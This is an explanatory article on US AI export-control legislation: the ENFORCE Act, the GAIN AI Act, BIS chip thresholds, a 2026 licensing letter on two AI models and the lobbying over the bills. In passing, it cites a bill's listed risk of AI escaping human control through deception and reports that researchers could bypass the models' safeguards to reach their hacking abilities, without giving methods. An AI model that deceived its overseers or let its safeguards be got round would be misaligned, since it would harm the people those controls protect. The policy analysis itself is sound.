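# The ENFORCE Act, the GAIN AI Act and later US bills on AI export controls

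## What does US export law already control, and what would the ENFORCE Act have added?

Export controls require sellers to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the US rules for civilian goods with military uses. Since 2022 it has applied them to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence, mainly to keep the best ones out of China. Congress long left the details to the executive branch, but since 2024 some members have tried to write them into law, first for AI models with the ENFORCE Act of 2024, then for chips with the GAIN AI Act of 2025. Neither passed, and in early December 2026 three successors to the GAIN AI Act were pending.

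BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which lets the President control exports, onward shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country. BIS exercises that power through the Export Administration Regulations, which list controlled items and the destinations for which each one needs a license. An export license is permission for a particular export. BIS reviews applications under a stated policy, which often determines the outcome. Applicants should expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial", while "case-by-case" review leaves the result open. ECRA also exempts BIS from most of the usual federal rulemaking procedures, so BIS can change a control within days.

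The chip rules use two measures. Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Performance density is TPP divided by the relevant chip area in square millimetres. BIS's first rule, in October 2022, used an early form of TPP. It covered chips that scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 (312 trillion operations times 16 bits). Nvidia cut the data-exchange rate to 400 gigabytes a second, kept the same computing power, and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test and added a performance density test, so that sellers could not avoid the TPP threshold by using clusters of smaller chips.

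| Tier for data-center chips, October 2023 | TPP | Performance density |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 4,800 or more | any |
| Strict | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It scores roughly 2,370 on TPP and 2.9 on density, just outside every row. Neither measure counts memory speed, which matters a lot when a finished model generates text, and the H20's memory was faster than that of Nvidia's flagship H100. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. In July the administration promised to grant the licenses, and in August Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December he allowed sales of the stronger H200 as well, all without a vote in Congress.

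Members of Congress who want a say in export controls need a bill that will pass, and few do. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy, has passed every year for more than six decades, so sponsors of unrelated measures try to add them to it. In the House, the Rules Committee picks the amendments that reach the floor. In the Senate, the bill's floor managers often bundle the amendments they have agreed to into one package, the manager's amendment. The chambers pass different versions, and the leaders of their armed services committees negotiate a single text, sometimes in a formal conference but in recent years mostly in private talks. The negotiators can drop a provision that one chamber passed or add one that neither did. Each chamber then votes on the text as a whole.

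### The ENFORCE Act's text

Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced H.R. 8315, the Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports (ENFORCE) Act, on May 8, 2024. His cosponsors were John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican and chairman of the House select committee on China; Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, that committee's senior Democrat; and Susan Wild, a Pennsylvania Democrat. In remarks printed in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024), McCaul argued that BIS could stop a shipment of chips but "lacks the clear legal authority to control the export of AI systems". A summary from the same committee said that a leading American company could sell its most powerful system to China without applying for a license.

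The bill as introduced, which AGORA's *ENFORCE Act* (2024) reproduces in full, defined an AI system as any software or hardware implementation of AI, including model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its outputs. A system was a "covered AI system" if it showed, or could foreseeably be modified to show, high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security and foreign policy. The text gave three examples: making weapons of mass destruction much easier to build or obtain, automating the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, and escaping human control through deception. A system that met this definition was covered even if it had safeguards against misuse. A system also qualified if it could reasonably be expected to have these abilities, for instance because it performed as well as a model in which they had emerged unexpectedly.

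Most of this language came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, as the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, pointed out in *Markup of H.R. 8315, the ENFORCE Act* (2024). But the order applied only to models with at least tens of billions of parameters, while the bill had no minimum size.

The definition was also temporary. Within 365 days, the Secretary of Commerce would have had to replace it by regulation, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, and could then have revised the replacement as necessary. The bill's only guidance was to weigh "technical and non-technical factors", including those that best promote national security.

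Two new powers depended on the definition of covered AI systems. ECRA already let the President control what Americans do anywhere in the world in connection with nuclear devices, missiles, chemical and biological weapons and a few other subjects. The bill would have added covered AI systems and certain emerging technologies to that list. The committee gave the example of a rule requiring American AI labs to run security checks before collaborating with labs linked to the Chinese military.

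The ENFORCE Act would also have let the President require an American person or company to get a license to export a covered system, "including items that are not subject to control" under ECRA. He could also have required a license for other activities that support a system's development, use or operation, and for services relating to the system, a clause that later proved more important than discussion at the time suggested.

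The bill's last section would have amended the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President restrict dealings with foreigners in a declared emergency. IEEPA protects "informational materials" from those restrictions, except for material already under export control, but the exception still cites a 1979 statute that ECRA replaced. The bill would have changed the citation to section 1754 of ECRA. It would also have added AI systems to that section, so a model under a license requirement would probably have lost the protection for informational materials.

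None of these sections imposed a control, so enactment alone would not have required exporters to obtain any new licenses. Both operative clauses use the word "may", and the committee's summary stressed that the bill gave BIS authority to impose controls "without requiring BIS to do so".

In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Bipartisan Coalition Introduces Monumental Bill*, the sponsors also promised that BIS would gain no authority over existing systems. But the bill has no cut-off date, so a model already on the market in May 2024 would have qualified if it met the definition.

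### Openly published models

The sharpest dispute was over models whose weights anyone can download. Posting a file online can count as an export because it makes the file available abroad. BIS's regulations exempt "published" software, meaning software that anyone can get and pass on without restriction, but the bill did not mention this exemption.

On May 21, 2024 the ACLU (2024) and three other groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote to the committee that the exemption might not be enough. Many "open" models come with conditions, such as research use only or a ban on harmful uses, and so may not count as distributed without restriction. The groups also raised the First Amendment, since a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech. Lawyers disagree about whether model weights alone are speech, but the bill covered the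 whole system, including code, so a court might require a narrow law aimed at proven risks. The groups doubted that the bill was narrow, because the words "such as by" made the three listed dangers only examples. They also considered the claim that AI made those dangers worse speculative. They asked for an instruction, in the statute or a committee report, that the exemption should accommodate open AI systems.

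At the markup the next day, McCaul answered that BIS could write controls on closed systems without "affecting open-source models". In September, supporters replied in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Coalition Letter* (2024) that BIS already exempts open-source technology and does not treat publication as an export. They added that nobody would specialize an open model for work such as bioweapon or missile development.

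The bill's text supports the critics. The exemption for published software is in BIS's own regulations, which BIS can rewrite. The exemption also works by placing that software outside the regulations, and the bill's license power expressly covered items outside them. Nothing in the bill as introduced would have stopped a future administration from requiring a license before an American company posted its model weights, though one added sentence could have settled the question.

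Evidence soon emerged against the supporters' prediction about how people would use open models. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* cites a Reuters report that institutions affiliated with the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on Llama, Meta's openly available model. The report is also a problem for McCaul, because if the bill did leave open models alone, it would not have covered the models that Chinese military researchers were using. In Axios' *Inside the AI export controls debate* (2024), Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center argued that controls on closed models would hold back companies like OpenAI and help open-source rivals like Meta, and that the government would struggle to track where the software went.

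Industry objected to licensing itself. The trade group SIIA warned that delays would let foreign firms under weaker safety rules take the market. It also argued that licensing does not suit AI models because they keep "learning and adapting", but the weights of most released models stay fixed until the developer changes them, and BIS has long licensed software that gets updates. SIIA proposed letting the reporting system under Biden's executive order mature first, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

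The critics' point about evidence is also weaker now, at least for cyberattacks. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) raises many doubts about BIS's legal reasoning, but accepts that the public record of the newest models' offensive capabilities gave the government a factual basis for concern.

### What happened to the bill

The committee approved the bill on May 22, 2024, by 43 votes to 3. McCaul then tried to attach the measure to the annual defense bill, the fiscal 2025 NDAA. On June 7, Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported a bipartisan amendment that would clarify BIS's authority to restrict exports of AI software to foreign adversaries. Members proposed more than 1,300 amendments to the defense bill, by MeriTalk's count, and the Rules Committee let 350 through.

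The list in the House Rules Committee's *House Report 118-551* (2024), dated June 11, does not include the AI amendment or anything else resembling the ENFORCE Act, and the report gives no reason for the omission. McCaul's name appears beside one entry, number 294, which orders a study of how military hospitals sterilize medical instruments. On September 18, the coalition led by the Foundation for American Innovation was still urging the House to pass the ENFORCE Act as a standalone bill. The House did not, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

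No member appears to have reintroduced the ENFORCE Act since. McCaul's next export control amendment to a defense bill, in June 2026, addressed how Commerce administers licenses. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* concerns licenses that BIS requires through "is-informed" letters, in which it tells a single company that a particular export now needs a license. Commerce had just used such a letter on an AI model.

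### Did BIS need the bill?

Lawyers disagreed in 2024 about whether the gap McCaul described existed. Fenwick's *Bipartisan Group Introduces Legislation to Control Exports of AI Systems* (2024) called it a "perceived gap" because ECRA already let BIS identify and regulate emerging technologies, and BIS had used that power on some specific kinds of AI software. In 2020, for example, BIS imposed a control on software for analyzing satellite images. CEPA's *Curbing Code* noted that existing rules could also block the sale of models that help to develop weapons. But *The ENFORCE Act* (Johnson, Galan and colleagues, 2024) said that BIS "arguably lacks the authority to regulate AI systems" without new legislation.

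The bill's wording supports the first camp. It refers to emerging technologies "identified as essential to the national security" under section 1758 of ECRA, which implies that the power to identify them already exists. It was still unclear whether BIS could use that power on a general-purpose model.

Eight months later, in January 2025, BIS acted without Congress and issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule is best known for its country-by-country caps on chip exports, but it also required a license to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted openly published weights, an exemption that the ACLU and its allies had wanted put in writing. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it, saying that it stifled innovation. The administration did not argue that BIS had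 lacked the power to issue the rule, and no court ruled on the question.

The second test, on June 12, 2026, was much more disruptive. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the AI company Anthropic an is-informed letter about its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to press reports cited by Mayer Brown, a US company had warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use their full hacking abilities. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Mittelsteadt's worry about tracking looks reasonable in hindsight. On June 26 Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5, and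 on June 30 he withdrew it for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Lutnick cited two existing powers. The first was section 1758's provision for interim controls on emerging technology. The second was a regulation on military-intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, which is an odd basis for an order that covered all foreign nationals.

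A more basic difficulty was whether using a model remotely counts as an "export". A customer who prompts a model receives an answer, but not the weights or the code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told industry that remote use of software, with no transfer of the technology behind it, is not an export. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considered the government's most likely reply, that a rival could copy a model's abilities by training on large numbers of its answers, and found it weak. Engineers can also work backward from a finished program to its source code, yet under BIS's rules, giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

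S&P Global (2026) reports that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. This appears to conflict with section 1758, under which an interagency process identifies the technologies that BIS may then control.

The sponsors were probably wrong that BIS lacked the power to control the sale of an American lab's model weights to a Chinese company. Under the law as it stood in 2024, BIS could very likely have required a license. The sponsors had a stronger case on the sale of access to a model, which they hardly mentioned. The ENFORCE Act would have let the President license "services relating to" a covered system, which plausibly includes answering a foreign customer's prompts. The act's definition of a covered system also fits the Anthropic case almost exactly, since that case involved automated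 discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities by a model whose safeguards users might get around. With the act in force, Lutnick could have sent much the same letter on far firmer legal ground. He could still have withdrawn it 18 days later, because the act contained no instructions for how the executive should use its new power.

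## What would the GAIN AI Act have required, and would it have worked?

The GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence) would have required BIS to refuse a license to sell advanced AI chips to China unless the seller had first offered them to American buyers. This would have left BIS much less choice than the ENFORCE Act would have.

The lead Senate sponsors were Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage*, Warren said the aim was to keep American customers from having to "wait in line behind China's tech giants". She and Banks submitted the first version on September 2, 2025, as amendment SA 3714 to the annual defense bill. The Senate passed the defense bill with similar text on October 9. On November 6, Banks, Warren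 and four colleagues introduced a heavily revised version as a separate bill, S. 3150.

### The procedure

Under SA 3714, which appears in full in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a sale to a Chinese buyer would have gone through these steps:

1. The seller posts a notice that American buyers can see, giving the price and quantity of the planned sale. BIS runs an online portal for these notices.
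2. American buyers get at least 15 business days to ask for some or all of the chips on the same terms.
3. The seller gives preference to any American buyer that asks.
4. In its license application, the seller certifies that it has done all this. It also certifies that it has no backlog of American requests for the same chip or a comparable one, that it cannot foresee the export causing a backlog or reducing production capacity for American buyers, and that it is not giving foreigners better prices or terms.
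5. If the certification is missing, BIS must deny the license.

A complete certification would not have guaranteed a license, because BIS could still have refused one after its usual review.

According to Mondaq, the version the Senate passed in October also required a promise that foreign buyers would not use the chips to compete with American companies outside their own home market. A seller could hardly know this in advance, and S. 3150 left the requirement out.

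### The September and November texts

S. 3150, published as the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), kept the procedure but changed most of the terms around it.

| | SA 3714 (September 2, 2025) | S. 3150 (November 6, 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| License needed for | All countries outside three groups of mostly allied and partner countries | Buyers located or headquartered in a country of concern, or with a parent company there |
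| Certification needed for | Countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, and countries hosting or planning to host those countries' military or intelligence facilities | Every sale that needs a license under the bill |
| Chips covered | Any chip above the thresholds | Only chips designed or marketed for data centers |
| Meaning of "backlog" | No definition | Documented American orders that the seller cannot fill within standard lead times |
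| How far ahead the seller must look | No limit | 12 months |
| Commercial secrets | Notice must give price and quantity | No duty to publish customers, contract terms, delivery dates or prices |

S. 3150 took its countries of concern from BIS's existing lists and added Hong Kong and Macau, for a total of about two dozen. It covered fewer countries than SA 3714 but was stricter about ownership. The November certification would have covered a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia, whereas SA 3714 went by the country where the chips ended up. Neither text covered a Chinese company that rented computing power from somebody else's data center.

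S. 3150 dropped SA 3714's requirement that an American buyer match the posted terms, and it let the seller keep the price private to protect commercial secrets. It is therefore unclear what the buyer would have had to pay, and BIS would have had to settle that by regulation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), the companion bill that Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced on October 31, kept the requirement and had no secrecy clause.

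S. 3150 and its House companion would also have eased licensing for American companies that run data centers abroad. BIS could have designated a company as a "trusted United States person", allowing it to send chips to its own facilities outside the countries of concern without some of the licenses that existing rules require. To qualify, a company would have needed security measures against diversion and regular audits or attestations. It would also have had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, and owners from countries of concern could have held no more than 10% of the company. The two bills waive partly different sections of BIS's regulations, so one of them probably contains a drafting error.

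### Would American buyers have come before allied ones?

SA 3714 required the certification only for embargoed countries and countries that host their facilities. It exempted the three allied groups, which include Britain, Japan and most of Europe, from its license rule altogether. A company shipping chips to Malaysia, which is in none of those groups, would have needed a license but would not have had to offer the chips to Americans first. Early coverage often got this wrong. Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025) reported that sellers would have to serve American buyers before customers in allied countries, including Britain and the rest of Europe.

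Supporters had encouraged the misreading. In *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*, Chris MacKenzie wrote for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that sellers would have to serve American customers before selling "abroad". In October, MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* correctly limited this requirement to sales "to countries of concern".

Tom's Hardware also reported that the amendment would have barred exports of any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more to any country. That provision came from the amendment's "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion with no legal force, and S. 3150 omitted it.

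### An order for 10,000 H20s

Both bills reused BIS's 2023 limits on TPP and performance density almost unchanged. Nvidia's H20, at 2,368 and 2.9, falls just outside those limits. But the bills also added a memory speed threshold of 1,400 gigabytes a second, which covered the H20 because its memory runs at about 4,000.

Suppose that SA 3714 had been law in September 2025 and a Chinese cloud company had ordered 10,000 H20s. Nvidia would have had to post the price and quantity and wait three weeks. Few American companies would have wanted the chip, because the H100 has more than six times its computing power, though some might have liked its fast memory for running finished models. If one of them had bought 2,000, Nvidia would then have had to certify that it had no American backlog for the remaining 8,000 H20s or for any "comparable" chip. The H100 and H200 belong to the same generation as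 the H20 and are plausibly comparable, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said on an August 27 earnings call that both were sold out. Nvidia could not safely have signed the certification, so BIS would have had to deny the license.

Under S. 3150 the outcome is harder to predict. The American buyer of the 2,000 chips would have lost its priority unless it took "material steps" towards the purchase within 15 business days. For the other 8,000, an American order for H200s would have counted as backlog only if a document specified quantity, price and delivery date and Nvidia could not deliver within a standard lead time. If customers normally waited nine months, a nine-month queue might not have counted as a backlog. Nvidia would also have had to look a year ahead and conclude that making and exporting the chips would not reduce critical production capacity for American customers.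 That conclusion would have been much easier to reach for chips already in a warehouse than for chips not yet made.

### Do sales to China leave American buyers short?

Nvidia said in September 2025 that selling H20s had no effect on its supply of other chips. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), in a letter to senators with the think tank American Compass, replied that the chips use the same scarce inputs: high-bandwidth memory, the substrates that chips sit on, and the packaging lines that join processor and memory. Both claims can be true, Nvidia's of H20s already made and the reply of new ones. Nvidia had written off $4.5 billion in H20 stock and purchase commitments after the April license requirement, and selling finished chips takes nothing from an American customer who wants a different model. But making new H20s can reduce the supply of other chips, because the H20 uses the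 same silicon as the H100 and each one takes up roughly as much factory space.

The evidence on whether chips were scarce is mixed. Late in 2024, Nvidia's Blackwell chips had a waiting list of about 12 months. In July 2025, however, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* cites his remark as evidence against the bill. Huang made his "sold out" remark in August. In October, according to Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025), Microsoft's finance chief said the company had lacked space and power rather than processors. Amazon's chief executive also named power as the likely bottleneck, but added that chips might become the bottleneck later. Also in October, SK Hynix, the leading maker of high-bandwidth memory,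 said that customers had already bought up its output for 2026.

There probably was a real shortage, but the biggest cloud companies had secured chips and were waiting for electricity, while smaller buyers were still waiting for chips. The bill would have done little for those smaller buyers. SA 3714's opening section listed small businesses, startups and universities as the buyers it was meant to help, but neither it nor S. 3150 reserved any chips for them. S. 3150 also barred BIS from choosing between competing American buyers, which left the choice to the seller, who has a strong incentive to favor its largest customers.

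The supply at stake was also limited. China accounted for about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Neither the sponsors' findings nor the supporters' letter names an American buyer who lost chips to a Chinese one.

### Was it a ban in practice?

John Neuffer (2025), head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, told congressional leaders that the certification in SA 3714 would be "virtually impossible" to make. He argued that manufacturers build many chips to order over several months, so an ordinary production schedule could count as a backlog. He also claimed that any American could hold up an export indefinitely by signaling an interest in buying. He overstated this, since the right of first refusal required a request on the posted terms. But SA 3714 never defined a "backlog of requests", so sellers would have had to guess what counted and risk penalties.

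In Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025), Banks himself says that under the bill, companies could not export chips to China if there was "a backlog or demand" for them at home. There is always some American demand for AI chips, so a rule on those terms would have banned their export to China.

Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that if chips were as plentiful as Nvidia said, the company could fill every American order, sign the certification and ship to China. That made it hard for Nvidia to maintain both that there was no shortage and that the bill would close the Chinese market. The argument works better for S. 3150 than for SA 3714, which did not define "backlog" and so might have blocked sales even when chips were plentiful.

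S. 3150 met most of Neuffer's complaints. It defined backlog, protected prices, left out chips for gaming consoles and exempted chips that a company makes only for its own use. It did little about his warning that the bill would freeze outdated thresholds, since BIS could have added new technical parameters only after 36 months and would have had no clear power to remove old ones. The clause on production capacity might have stopped most sales in a boom, because when a factory is running at its limit, every wafer for China is one fewer for an American customer. S. 3150 would therefore probably have blocked sales of newly made chips while production lines were full and allowed them otherwise.

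That on-and-off restriction fits poorly with the security argument. If H20s help the Chinese military, they do so whether or not Nvidia has caught up with its American orders. Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (2025) and CSIS call the bill protectionist for this reason. CSIS adds that it would ration chips that are not otherwise restricted for Chinese users, which is wrong at least for the H20, which had needed a license since April 2025. Supporters can reply that the AI race depends on each country's computing power, so a sale to China during a shortage does more harm because it also takes a chip from an American lab. The bill would have prevented only sales of that kind.

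### Could BIS have checked the certification?

The seller itself would have certified the state of its order book. Both texts would have required BIS to write rules on record-keeping and on penalties for misrepresentation. S. 3150 also included a useful check by requiring the seller to base its forecast on what it knew, including what it had told investors. Nvidia could not easily have told shareholders that everything was sold out and then certified that it foresaw no backlog.

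Brookings has the opposite worry, that regulators could punish honest sellers for not foreseeing a shortage that looks obvious in hindsight. S. 3150 limits that risk because the test is what the company could "reasonably foresee" from information it had at the time. But "commercially standard" lead times is a vague term, as Brookings says. It could hurt a seller who promises cautious delivery dates and help one who sets every date so late that no order can miss it.

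A more serious gap was that S. 3150 required license applicants to certify only about requests they had received themselves, yet Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers and distributors. A server maker with no unfilled American orders could truthfully have reported no backlog while Nvidia had a long one. The clause on production capacity might have applied to such a sale if BIS had read it strictly.

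BIS also might not have wanted to check sellers' certifications. Both texts required it to deny an application that lacked a certification, but neither required it to verify one. An administration that favored sales to China, as Trump's did by the summer of 2025, could have accepted certifications with little evidence behind them. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), a release from Senator Jim Banks' office, says that his successor bill would require the Commerce Department, rather than the seller, to certify to Congress that exports would not undermine American supply. It also says that the administration's January 2026 rule on H200 sales had already incorporated GAIN's "core principles".

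Certification would not have stopped smugglers. The supporters' letter cites investigations that found at least $1 billion worth of high-end Nvidia chips had reached China illegally within three months of controls being tightened.

### Would it have helped Chinese chipmakers?

CSIS argues that controls push Chinese customers towards suppliers such as Huawei and lead engineers to design products without American parts. It quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, who feared that developing countries would end up running Huawei hardware and Chinese models. Brookings adds that American sellers might stop selling to China rather than announce every planned sale, and that buyers will offer less for chips they know an American can take at the last minute.

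China was trying to replace foreign chips before any of these controls existed. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* dates the national plan to 2014 and describes its goal as a world-leading industry in every part of the supply chain by 2030. In August 2025, weeks after Washington promised to reopen H20 sales, Chinese authorities were discouraging local companies from buying the chip, according to press reports. Beijing evidently wanted to build up its own suppliers even when American chips were available.

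More orders would not have led Huawei to make many more chips in the short run, because its production capacity was limited. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. The argument that export limits help Chinese chipmakers is stronger over several years, because guaranteed customers give them the money and confidence to expand.

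The cost to American companies is also easy to overstate. Reason cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study that found export controls wiped $130 billion off the market value of affected American suppliers within 20 days. Those controls cut off customers without supplying replacements. The GAIN AI Act, at least in its November form, would have blocked sales mainly when American buyers were waiting for the same production capacity, so a seller could have recovered much of the lost revenue by selling to them. The seller would still have lost Chinese customers, who would have had good reason to avoid a supplier that could deliver only when Americans did not want the chips.

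## Why did Congress drop the GAIN AI Act in December 2025?

The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act as part of the annual defense bill, but House and Senate negotiators left it out of the final text. They most likely dropped it because the White House opposed it and the House had never voted for it. Nvidia also lobbied hard against the act, but its influence is hard to separate from the administration's own wish to sell chips to China.

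### From the Senate floor to private talks

Banks and Warren submitted their amendment on September 2, 2025. Three days later, Neuffer asked congressional leaders to keep the act out of "the final legislation" when they reconciled the House and Senate bills. The chip industry was therefore preparing for those negotiations five weeks before the Senate voted. On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the Senate's two party leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer, to keep the act in the bill.

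The House passed its defense bill on September 10, by 231 votes to 196. That bill contained neither the GAIN AI Act nor two other export control proposals, according to Akin's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025). Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, backed the act and put it in his manager's amendment.

The Senate passed its defense bill 77 to 20 on October 9. Senators were voting on the whole bill, so the tally does not show how many of them supported the GAIN AI Act.

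The Senate passed a version of the September text before Banks and Warren introduced the revised version on November 6. Senators therefore never voted on the revised version's clearer definition of a backlog or its easier licensing for American companies with data centers abroad.

Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced their House bill on October 31. That was too late for the House's defense bill, which had passed seven weeks earlier, but the negotiators could still have used the new bill's text. In November the sponsors were considering attaching the act to the final defense bill, according to Particle News, a news aggregator. It is unclear whether the negotiators considered the October text, the November text or both.

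### Who wanted what

Nvidia argued that the act would restrict global competition, and that it was unnecessary because the company would not deprive American customers of chips. Nvidia also had a growing market to protect, since the White House was considering exports of the H200 and the act would have required a certification for each of those sales.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) represents chipmakers generally, but its position was not independent of Nvidia's. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, was a longtime SIA board member and helped direct the SIA's lobbying.

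David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wanted American chips to dominate world markets. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that by late September he was urging Senate Republicans to drop the act. The administration also feared that the act would conflict with its recent deals on chip sales to China. One deal promised the government a share of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales in China, so each refused license would have cost the government money.

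The sponsors had hoped to win the administration over with an "America first" bill. Their Senate cosponsors were Republicans Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick and Democrats Schumer and Chris Coons, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Sen. Banks 'Very Suspicious' Of Nvidia Opposition*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which neither bought nor sold chips, wanted to keep scarce computing power in the United States. Its president, Brad Carson, argued in Gizmodo that American researchers and companies could not use any advanced chip that was sold abroad.

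Microsoft publicly supported the act. The evidence that Amazon and Anthropic supported it is weaker and comes mainly from a November *Wall Street Journal* report. According to that report, officials at Amazon's cloud unit had privately told Senate staff that they supported the act, Anthropic also backed it, and Meta and Google had taken no position. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic did not immediately respond to its questions. A December Bloomberg article, which Transport Topics reprinted as *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, also counts Amazon among the supporters but gives no source.

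investingLive (2025) links the support of all three companies to the November bill's exemption for trusted companies. For the cloud companies this is plausible, since the exemption would have made it easier to supply their own foreign data centers. Priority for new chips was probably worth less to Microsoft, which had said it was short of space and power rather than processors. But this is an inference from their business interests, since neither company is quoted giving the exemption as its reason.

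The explanation fits Anthropic poorly, because the company rented most of its computing power in 2025 and could hardly have used the exemption. It had more to gain from limits on its Chinese competitors' supply of chips.

### How much did Nvidia spend?

Banks said in December 2026 that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill. Based on official disclosures, $5 million is a plausible total for all of Nvidia's lobbying in 2025, but not for this bill alone.

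By mid-November 2025, Nvidia had disclosed about $3.5 million in federal lobbying spending for the year, according to Particle News. Companies must report this spending every quarter, so the figure would cover January to September, an average of nearly $1.2 million a quarter. At that rate, the full-year total would have been about $4.7 million.

That money paid for lobbying on every federal issue that concerned Nvidia. The GAIN AI Act became public only in September, so most of the spending before then must have gone to other matters, such as the license requirement for the H20. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, looks at which chip bills Nvidia's lobbying reports name, but the law does not require a company to divide its spending among those bills. The claim about dozens of lobbyists has the same problem, because the reports list lobbyists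 under broad subjects such as trade or defense, and each subject can include several bills.

CBS News gives a much larger figure, nearly $10.5 million, for a lobbying effort that Teter helped run. It describes the effort's aim as preserving the industry's ability to sell technology to China, which is far broader than defeating the GAIN AI Act. The figure therefore cannot confirm Banks's claim.

Lobbying spending alone also does not explain the result well. Microsoft and Amazon both supported the bill, and for years they have reported spending more on federal lobbying than Nvidia, which opposed it. However, they may have put much less effort into this bill than Nvidia did, and Amazon kept its support private.

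### Huang's visit on December 3

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, came to Washington on December 3, 2025, as the negotiators were finishing the defense bill. He met Trump and, separately, Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. Outside the office of House Speaker Mike Johnson, he told reporters that he was in town to "answer questions about AI".

Both meetings were private. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters source who said that Huang and Trump discussed export limits on AI chips. Huang also told members of Congress that differing state laws would hold back AI. According to Fortune (2025), John Kennedy of Louisiana, a Republican on the committee, told reporters that he did not consider Huang an objective source on whether to sell chips to China. Warren accused Huang of lobbying to kill the GAIN AI Act, according to the Senate Banking Committee.

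Huang's visit probably came too late to cause lawmakers to drop the act. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) appeared at 12:50 p.m. Washington time that day and reported that they had already left it out. Bloomberg's source, a person familiar with the bill, warned that this could still change, so the visit may have helped keep the act out. Nvidia's earlier lobbying could have contributed to the original decision.

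### Which explanation fits best?

The best-documented explanation is that the House had not passed the GAIN AI Act. Its negotiators therefore had no text of their own to defend, and the Senate side could easily concede the act.

But the GAIN AI Act's absence from the House bill cannot fully explain why Congress dropped it. Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* (2025) reported that a measure restricting American investment in Chinese technology was due to go into the final bill. That measure became law even though the House bill had lacked it too. The negotiators were evidently willing to accept a Senate provision aimed at China when they had enough agreement on it.

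White House opposition helps explain why Congress treated the GAIN AI Act differently. Akin described Sacks's campaign in September. On November 20, Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) reported that White House officials were urging members of Congress to reject the act. The report relies on unnamed sources, but it fits the administration's public decisions to reopen sales of the H20 and then, on December 8, to allow sales of the H200.

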